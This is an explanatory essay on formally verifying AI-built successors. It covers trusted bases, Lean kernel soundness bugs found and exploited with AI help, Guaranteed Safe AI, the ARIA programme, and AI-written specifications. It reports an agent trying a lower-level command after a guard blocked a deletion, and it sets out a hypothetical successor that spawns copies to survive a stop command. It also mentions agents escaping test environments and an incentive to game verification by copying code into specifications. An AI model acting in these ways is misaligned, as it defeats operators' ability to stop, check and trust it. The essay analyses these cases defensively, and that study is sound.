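The guards also run under the same computer account as the agents, so an agent that got around one guard could alter the others. One agent tried to get around a guard even though it was not trying to cheat. The guard had blocked it from deleting a leftover branch of code, so it tried a lower-level command that the guard did not cover, and a separate permission system stopped it. The enforcement should therefore run somewhere the agents cannot modify, like the runtime that kept the scores for Li and colleagues' self-modifying Lean agents.

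Independent review caught errors that the agents' own tests missed. The specification for the translation failed four of its six reviews, although the agents' tool reported complete success each time. In the fourth, a reviewer got a false proof accepted because two trusted programs split the same text into symbols differently.

### What the farm still trusts

The trusted base still includes:

- Isabelle's kernel and code generator
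- the compilers
- Verus's standard library and the part of Verus that first translates Rust
- the programs that read input files
- the functions that print verdicts
- the tools that enforce the farm's rules
- the specifications and their copies in Verus.

A person has to review about 5,100 lines of specifications, compared with about 132,000 lines of Isabelle and Rust that the agents wrote. But the trusted base also includes about 9,800 lines of parsers, printing code and enforcement tools that no human has reviewed. The agents' tests for one parser missed 15 of 18 deliberate errors, three of which could have made a false result look proved. After the agents added 101 tests, the suite caught all 18.

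Verus has at least three known bugs that let a false claim verify. They make Verus turn the program into the wrong query, which the farm would certify because that query really has no solution. Philipp argues that the bugs do not affect the farm's checkers, whose code avoids the constructs that trigger them.

A specification may also permit harmful behavior. The specification for the four-clause certificates requires only that the checker never accept a false claim, so a checker could secretly reject one customer's valid certificates and still meet it.

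All the agents used models from one family, so separate reviewers may miss the same errors. Philipp suggests using a second model family for one member of each pair.

### Proof checkers that come with proofs

Isabelle's kernel is a program, so in principle people could verify it too. They have already done this for some proof checkers.

Jared Davis's theorem prover Milawa begins with a simple checker that accepts only elementary steps. A user can replace it with a faster checker that takes larger steps, but must first prove, using the current checker, that

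if the new checker accepts a proof of A, then the original checker would accept some proof of A.

Löb's theorem does not prevent this, because the statement is only that the larger steps can be expanded into elementary ones, not that A is true. Davis used this method to build a series of checkers, each of which verified the next. Unlike the tower of theories, this series does not get weaker. Its later checkers accept proofs of the same theorems and only check them faster. Davis and Magnus Myreen later proved in HOL4, down to the machine code, that Milawa accepts only true statements of its logic.

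Candle is a version of the proof assistant HOL Light that runs on CakeML. Its developers proved in HOL4 that it accepts only theorems that are valid in its logic, and CakeML's compiler, which compiled itself, extends this guarantee to machine code. The certificate checker cake_lpr has the same kind of guarantee. Philipp's checker was about eight times as fast as cake_lpr on the certificates he compared, but it relies on the unverified Rust compiler.

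Researchers have also formalised the logic of Rocq inside Rocq and proved that a checker for much of it is correct. They had to assume that calculations in the logic always end. Rocq cannot prove this about itself, because the proof would imply that Rocq is consistent. Mario Carneiro has written Lean4Lean, a full checker for Lean written in Lean, and has proved parts of it correct.

### Where the checking has to stop

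The proof of Candle's correctness relies on HOL4, which is also a program. Candle could recheck the proof, but a faulty checker might accept a faulty proof of its own correctness.

Even with a perfect kernel, trusting a proof requires trusting the theory that the kernel implements. *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* (2026) explains that what must be true of the theory depends on the claim. Suppose a theory T proves that an agent never answers `unlock`. If the claim were false, the agent would answer `unlock` to some request after a finite number of steps, and those steps could be written out as a proof in T. T would then be inconsistent, so the claim is true as long as T is consistent. For other claims, such as "the agent answers every request", consistency is not enough, and T has to be sound.

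If T is consistent, it cannot prove its own consistency, as the argument from Löb's theorem showed. Such a proof would give no reason to trust T, because an inconsistent theory proves everything, including its own consistency. A stronger theory can prove that T is consistent, but then people have to trust the stronger theory. The proof about Candle, for example, assumes a universe of sets whose existence HOL cannot prove.

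Verifying a checker is still worthwhile because it makes the trusted base much easier to examine. Instead of thousands of lines of code, people have to trust a definition of the logic, a model of the processor, and axioms that mathematicians have used for decades without finding a contradiction. They also have to trust the program that checked the proof of the checker's correctness, so it makes sense to check that proof with more than one program.

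### Independent kernels and the bugs of 2026

Lean's official kernel has no complete proof of correctness, so it could have a soundness bug, which would let it accept a false statement. *The Equational Theories Project* (2025) notes that someone can use such a bug to prove `False`. Every other statement then follows. Independent kernels are the main protection, and Lean has several, including Lean4Lean and Chris Bailey's nanoda, which is written in Rust.

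The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* distinguishes honest attempts, which may contain mistakes, from proofs that may be trying to mislead. For high-risk cases, among which it lists "unaligned AI", The Lean Language Reference recommends a tool called comparator:

1. A person writes the theorem statement in a trusted environment.
2. Comparator builds the submitted proof in a sandbox and exports it as data.
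3. Outside the sandbox, Lean's kernel, an independent kernel or both check the exported proof against the trusted statement.

The export matters because Lean source code can run programs while Lean builds it, and such a program could interfere with a kernel running in the same process. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) reports that Patrick Hulin used GPT-5.6 Sol to find a kernel bug that a malicious program could exploit only in this way, so the bug did not affect comparator. TASR's *Experti potvrdili dôkaz Riemannovej hypotézy matematika L. Alpögeho* reports that the independent checks of the Riemann Hypothesis proof also used an exported version.

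On 25 July 2026, three days after the fix for Hulin's bug, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous unsolved problem about whole numbers. He had produced it with AI assistance, and it passed both Lean's kernel and a week-old version of nanoda. De Moura explains, in an account excerpted in skybrian-links' *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, that the two kernels had different bugs. Lean's kernel failed to check an expression in one particular place. The old version of nanoda did check that place, but it failed to verify a name inside certain expressions. The false proof put an expression of that kind in the place that Lean's kernel did not check.

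The Lean developers released a fix within an hour of receiving a short proof of `False` on 28 July. Comparator alone would not have prevented the problem, and users also needed an up-to-date nanoda, according to The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026). The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) lists further soundness fixes from August, including one for another bug that affected comparator when it ran without an independent kernel.

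In September, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI reported three more ways to prove `False`, which he had found with the company's internal models. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) describes which other kernels they affected. The table compares these with the July bug:

| Bug in Lean's official kernel | nanoda | Lean4Lean |
|---|---|---|
| Missing check inside nested types (July) | Current version unaffected | Affected |
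| Answers that depended on earlier questions | Rejected both known exploits | Not stated |
| Missing check on what counts as a proposition | Accepted the false proof | Believed unaffected |
| Counter that could overflow and corrupt memory | Unaffected | Runs on the same faulty software |

Nanoda and Lean4Lean each missed at least one problem, but in every row of the table at least one of them was unaffected, rejected the known exploits or probably lacked the bug. Lean4Lean had the July bug because Carneiro had adapted the relevant code from the official kernel, so a separate checker can still share the kernel's bugs.

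The argument from Hindustan Times that a bug in one kernel is unlikely to recur in another holds well for accidental errors. If each of two kernels accepted one faulty proof in a million, and their errors were independent, both would accept only one in a trillion. But an agent searching for a way to get a faulty proof accepted can use a different bug in each kernel, as long as one proof triggers both, as Kumar's did.

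*Why is it all in the kernel?*, a Machine Logic blog post about the Collatz case, notes that people have found soundness bugs in Isabelle as well as Lean. This matters for the farm because its guarantees depend on Isabelle's kernel.

The AI models that could exploit these bugs also helped people find and fix them. A developer who keeps the exported proofs can check them again whenever someone repairs a kernel. But if a successor is already running when its proof fails the new check, the developer needs a way to stop it and return to a version whose proof still passes.

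## From a proved program to a safe system: specifications and models of the world

A successor with a valid proof, checked by a proof checker with no bugs, can still do harm if the specification leaves out something people wanted or the proof assumes something false about the successor's surroundings.

For example, an AI agent writes a successor that will run for weeks in a data centre, and people want to be able to switch it off. They write this specification:

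whenever the operator presses stop, the successor's process halts within 10 seconds.

The builder supplies a valid proof. But the successor has also scheduled a job that starts a new copy of it every hour. When the operator presses stop, the process halts after two seconds, but a copy is running within the hour. The successor has still met its specification, which covers only one process and not its copies, and this is an example of the specification gap.

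The operator adds a requirement that nothing the successor started may run after those 10 seconds, and the builder proves that too. The new proof uses a model of the data centre in which the network delivers every message within a second. On the real network, a faulty switch drops the stop message, so the successor keeps running. This difference between the model and the real network is the world-model gap. The theorem is still true, but it applies only to networks that behave like the model.

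### The case for proof

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue that proof is the only path to general AI that people can be certain of controlling. However intelligent a system becomes, it cannot prove a false statement or do something provably impossible, and people can check its proofs with little computation and without trusting it. They think training a model to share human preferences is valuable but inadequate, because they expect hostile AIs to find and exploit any remaining weaknesses.

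Tegmark and Omohundro propose that AI systems discover useful algorithms and knowledge, then turn them into ordinary code with proofs. Computer hardware would run only code with a suitable proof. They expect the deployed systems will generally not be neural networks, which would avoid the difficulty of verifying weights. But someone would first have to extract what a network has learned and express it as code, and the interpretability research described earlier is far from doing that for a large language model.

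Other machines, such as DNA synthesisers, would also operate only with a proof of safety. Tegmark and Omohundro also propose "meta-contracts", which limit how anyone may change the other rules, perhaps by requiring a vote. A system that modifies itself would need something like this to stop a successor from relaxing its own restrictions.

The argument supports a narrower claim than "only path" suggests. A system can be safe without a proof, as the agent G was, although other people would have less reason to rely on it. A proof also gives certainty only about the properties in its specification. Tegmark and Omohundro think it is quite easy to specify that nobody can access a computer without valid credentials, but an attacker with a stolen password has valid credentials. They also mention that for 15 years the code that prevented an unauthorised launch of US nuclear missiles was 00000000.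 During those years, a proof that no missile could launch without the correct code would still have been valid.

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, make the model of the surroundings an explicit part of the guarantee. Tegmark, Omohundro and Stuart Russell are among the co-authors. The approach has three components:

- The world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings.
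- The specification states which effects are acceptable.
- The verifier shows that the system meets the specification if the world behaves like the model.

Such a guarantee can be a probability. A verifier might prove that, in the world model, a new controller for a power grid has less than a one-in-a-million chance of causing a blackout this year. But if the model could understate that chance by as much as one in a thousand, the proof shows only that the real chance is below about one in a thousand. Lowering that limit much would require a more accurate model, because a tighter proof could reduce it by at most one in a million.

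### ARIA changes course

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has committed £59 million to a programme based on these ideas. Dalrymple originally directed it, and the plan in early 2024 was to show that frontier AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies its safety.

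Two years later the programme had changed considerably. In a November interview, ARIA (2025) says it stopped a strand of work that would have developed specialised AI for the programme, because general-purpose models were improving so quickly that Dalrymple expected many of the necessary capabilities to arrive by default. It redirected the strand's £18 million to tools for modelling and verification. Nora Ammann, who now directs the programme, adds in *Safeguarded AI*, the revised programme thesis of May 2026, that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely. The programme ends in late 2027.

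ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page also says that one of the programme's hypotheses, that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available, had proved false. ARIA cancelled a planned second round of projects on physical systems and turned first to cybersecurity, where it is spending £22 million on eight projects. Their targets include code on millions of Android devices and software that contains AI agents.

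ARIA's reasons for the change concern the speed of AI progress, so the change is not evidence that guarantees about physical systems are impossible. It moves the programme to a field where world models are easier to write, because people designed the processors and programming languages and can define what they should do. There is also good evidence that verified software can resist attacks outside the laboratory. Ammann cites a US defence programme in which verified components such as seL4 withstood sustained attacks by test teams on real systems, including a manned helicopter.

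### Can anyone prove something about the physical world?

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, doubts that proofs can give strong guarantees about the physical world. He argues that we have nothing close to a complete set of symbolic rules from which to derive physics, chemistry and biology, and that even with such rules we would need very accurate data about the starting conditions. Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects on similar grounds in a talk, *Formal Verification is Overrated*, saying that one proposal would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. He broadly favours using AI to write verified software, but does not consider it a substitute for work on AI safety.

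People and other machines are hard to model too. Suppose an AI agent writes new controllers for warehouse carts. If the model allows a person to step directly in front of a cart at any moment, no moving cart is provably safe. If the model assumes that people always stay three metres away, a proof is possible, but somebody has to make sure they do. A probabilistic model is a compromise, but its data may come from a time when the carts were slower and people behaved differently around them. The model may also omit something important that no sensor measures.

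The cart's camera is also hard to specify, because nobody can formally define what a person looks like. Engineers can avoid needing that definition by specifying the whole cart instead, requiring that it never hit any object. They can then work out how accurately the camera must judge distances for the cart to meet that requirement. They still need evidence that the camera is that accurate.

Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* replies to Dickson and Hatfield-Dodds. Part of the dispute is about whether a crude model can be useful if it errs on the safe side, meaning that it allows everything that can really happen and perhaps more. For the cart, such a model could be very simple. A cart that travels at *v* metres per second and slows by *a* metres per second every second needs

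*v*² / (2*a*)

metres to stop. Suppose the speed is at most 2, and tests on the warehouse floor suggest that *a* is about 1. The builder proves the controller safe for every *a* of at least 0.8, so the cart needs at most 4 / 1.6 = 2.5 metres. If the controller brakes at 3 metres from an obstacle, the spare half metre allows for a delay of a quarter of a second before the brakes engage. The proof needs no theory of how rubber grips concrete. It needs only a lower limit on braking, a limit on the delay, and an obstacle that stays where it is.

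A margin does not help when conditions are far outside the model. If spilled oil reduces *a* to 0.5, the cart needs 4 metres to stop and hits the obstacle.

In a comment on Ammann's reply, one critic calls it "risible" to claim that such approximations can be both sound and informative. The critic also thinks that monitoring a system while it runs is an excellent idea, but would be pointless if there were a guarantee. The cart is a counterexample to the first objection, though a cart on a flat floor is among the simplest physical systems. Monitoring would be pointless if the guarantee were unconditional, but the cart's guarantee depends on a condition that a monitor can check. If a brake test shows poor grip, the controller can reduce the speed to 1.5 metres per second, at which the cart stops within 2.25 metres even on the oil, or about 2.6 metres with the delay.

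Narrow specifications make proofs easier partly because they guarantee less. A DNA synthesiser could prove, without any model of biology, that a requested sequence is not on a list of known dangerous ones, but the sequence of a new pathogen would pass. Proving that a product is harmless would require the model of human biology that Hatfield-Dodds considers far out of reach.

A builder can sometimes change the design so that the proof assumes less about the world. The successor in the data centre could run on a lease, a permission that expires unless the operator renews it. The successor requests a renewal every few seconds. If the operator grants the request, the successor may run for 9.9 seconds, counted on its own clock from the moment it sent the request. To stop it, the operator refuses all further requests. Even if the clock runs 1% slow, the last lease ends within 9.9 / 0.99 = 10 seconds.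 A lost message now makes the successor stop early instead of letting it run on, so the proof depends on the clock but no longer on the network. The proof would fail if somebody paused the machine and the clock stopped too.

### When a limit in the records holds in the world

A verified system usually enforces limits on records, such as the amount an agent has committed to spend, while people care about the money itself. Ciliberto and colleagues give two conditions that together ensure a guarantee about the records also holds in the world. They do this for the Airlock, which checks a proof before each of the agent's actions. One of their examples is an agent that manages a small investment portfolio and can also send email and publish posts.

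Let *w* be the actual state of the world and *s* the state of the records. Write ρ(*w*, *s*) for "*s* is a valid description of *w*". A valid description can be incomplete or cautious, for example by recording the most an order could cost. The conditions are:

- **Fidelity.** The records describe the world when the contract starts, and every operation preserves this. If ρ(*w*, *s*) holds when an operation begins, then ρ(*w*′, *s*′) holds for every *w*′ and *s*′ that can occur while it runs.
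- **Adequacy.** For every *w* and *s*, if ρ(*w*, *s*) holds and *s* satisfies the contract's clauses, then *w* is safe.

The theorem follows because Ciliberto and colleagues had already proved that the clauses hold in the records at every instant. By fidelity, the records describe the world at every instant, and by adequacy, any world described by records that satisfy the clauses is safe.

Suppose the owner wants the agent to spend at most 5,000 EUR and never make the portfolio public. For spending, ρ means that the actual charges are no more than the recorded commitments, and the clause limits those commitments to 5,000 EUR. Then

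actual charges ≤ recorded commitments ≤ 5,000.

Suppose the agent has recorded commitments of 4,990 EUR, all of which fall due, and the broker adds a fee of 15 EUR that the records omit. The records still satisfy the clause, but the owner has paid 5,005 EUR, so fidelity has failed. For privacy, suppose the clauses forbid the agent to post the portfolio on a social network, and the agent emails it to a newsletter that prints it. The records describe every message correctly and satisfy every clause, but the portfolio is public, so adequacy has failed.

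The same analysis applies to the successor in the data centre. The original specification was inadequate because the record of the halted process could be perfectly accurate while a copy was still running. If the operator's screen shows "stopped" one second after a message is sent, but the message never arrives, the record lacks fidelity.

How long a record stays true depends on what it means. "The service quoted 50 EUR at 10:00" remains true whatever happens to the price, while "the price is 50 EUR" may be false a second later. A builder can therefore make fidelity easier to prove by recording past events, but adequacy may then be harder to prove, because an old price might not show that an order is safe now.

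The two conditions are sufficient but not necessary, since a system with a false record may still be safe by luck. They also assume, as before, that the agent can act on the world only through the Airlock, or at least that the models cover whatever else it can do. An assumption of this kind proved false in 2026, when AI agents got out of test environments that were supposed to be isolated.

### Someone to answer for each assumption

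Some assumptions will remain that nobody can prove. Ciliberto and colleagues suggest recording each one together with whoever undertakes to answer for it. For the successor on a lease, part of the record might look like this:

| Assumption | Who might answer for it | How to look for a failure |
|---|---|---|
| The successor's clock runs at most 1% slow | Data-centre operator | Compare it with other clocks |
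| Nobody pauses the machine and its clock together | Data-centre operator | Inspect the record of pauses |
| Every process the successor starts stops with it | Developer of the harness | Search the machines for leftover processes |
| The specification covers what people meant by "stop" | Whoever approved the specification | Try to design a harmful successor that meets it |

Recording a name next to each assumption gives somebody a reason to check it, and after a change to the data centre the record shows which guarantees need to be rechecked. The assumption may still be false, and compensation cannot undo every harm.

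### Who writes the specification?

An agent that builds successors can usually write their specifications too, often faster than a person could. Tegmark and Omohundro want people to remain in charge of this step, with AI helping them check that nothing important is missing. Ammann expects trust to rest mainly on specifications and assumptions as AI takes over the proofs, so ARIA is also funding tools that help people write and audit them. The thesis also asks how the people a system affects could help decide which risks are acceptable, a question that a proof cannot settle.

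The evidence on AI-written specifications is mixed and mostly concerns small programs. Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, reports that AI-written postconditions caught one in eight real bugs in a collection from large Java projects, including some that an established tool had missed. The models in that work, such as GPT-4, are now old.

In *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026), Yang, Li and colleagues had experts write specifications in Rocq for 164 small programming tasks, and asked six models to do the same. To test a specification, an AI prover tried to show that it accepted known correct outputs, about 756 per task on average, and that it wrongly accepted any of ten incorrect ones. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, passed on 28% of the tasks. But when the same prover tried the correct outputs on the experts' specifications, it succeeded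 on only 30%, so much of the failure probably lies with the prover. Yang and colleagues also cite CLEVER, a 2025 benchmark that requires a specification, a program and all the proofs together. The success rate there was 0.6%, which is so low that it is hard to tell whether the specifications or the proofs were at fault.

A more worrying problem appears when the program is wrong. A faithful specification should make the verifier reject it. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, gave three models requirements in plain English, each with a C program, without saying whether the program was correct. Of the 1,403 programs, 903 were wrong.

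For each model, the researchers could classify the specification as faithful for only about a quarter of the wrong programs (26% for GPT-5.5). When GPT-5.5 wrote a valid specification, the verifier accepted the wrong program in 33 of 727 cases, and in 27 of those 33 the model had described the bug as intended behaviour. GPT-5.4-mini did worse, with the verifier accepting the wrong program in 83 of 490 cases.

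The low rates of faithful specifications probably understate what current models can do. The models ran with extended reasoning turned off, and the automatic method could not classify 303 of GPT-5.5's specifications. People who examined a sample of 50 judged 15 faithful, while the automatic method found only seven. But having the model work out the requirement before it saw the code made almost no difference across the three models.

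One of the correct programs shows how copying the code can make verification easier. The requirement describes a series of shapes that starts with a single cell, and each later shape adds a border of cells to the one before. The program returns the number of cells in the *n*th shape as 2*n*(*n* − 1) + 1. When GPT-5.5 saw only the code, it copied this formula into the specification, and the verifier accepted it immediately. When it also saw the requirement, it described the growth step by step, which was closer to the requirement, but the verifier could not complete the proof. If the program had mistakenly returned 2*n*² − 1, a specification that copied that formula would probably have passed just as easily.

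Wang and colleagues found the same pattern overall. On correct programs, specifications passed 23% of the time when the models saw only the code, 18% when they also saw the requirement, and 9% when they saw the requirement but not the program's body. An agent rewarded for getting its successors verified would therefore have a reason to write specifications from the code.

Splitting the work partly addresses the low figure for models that could not see the program body. The builder can supply the loop invariants and other details that depend on the code, since the verifier checks them. Somebody else can write the preconditions and postconditions from the requirement alone and freeze them before the builder starts. A second AI agent could do this, but it might misread the requirement the same way the builder does, so a person should still review the conditions it writes.

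A specification that is adequate for one version of an agent may not be adequate for its successors. Suppose people approve clauses that prevent an agent from putting customers' records in files or emails that leave the company. A later version gains the ability to make phone calls and reads the records aloud to someone outside the company. This version satisfies every clause, and all the proofs are valid, but the clauses no longer keep the records private. People therefore need to review the specification whenever a successor gains a new way to affect the world, even if its text hasn't changed.
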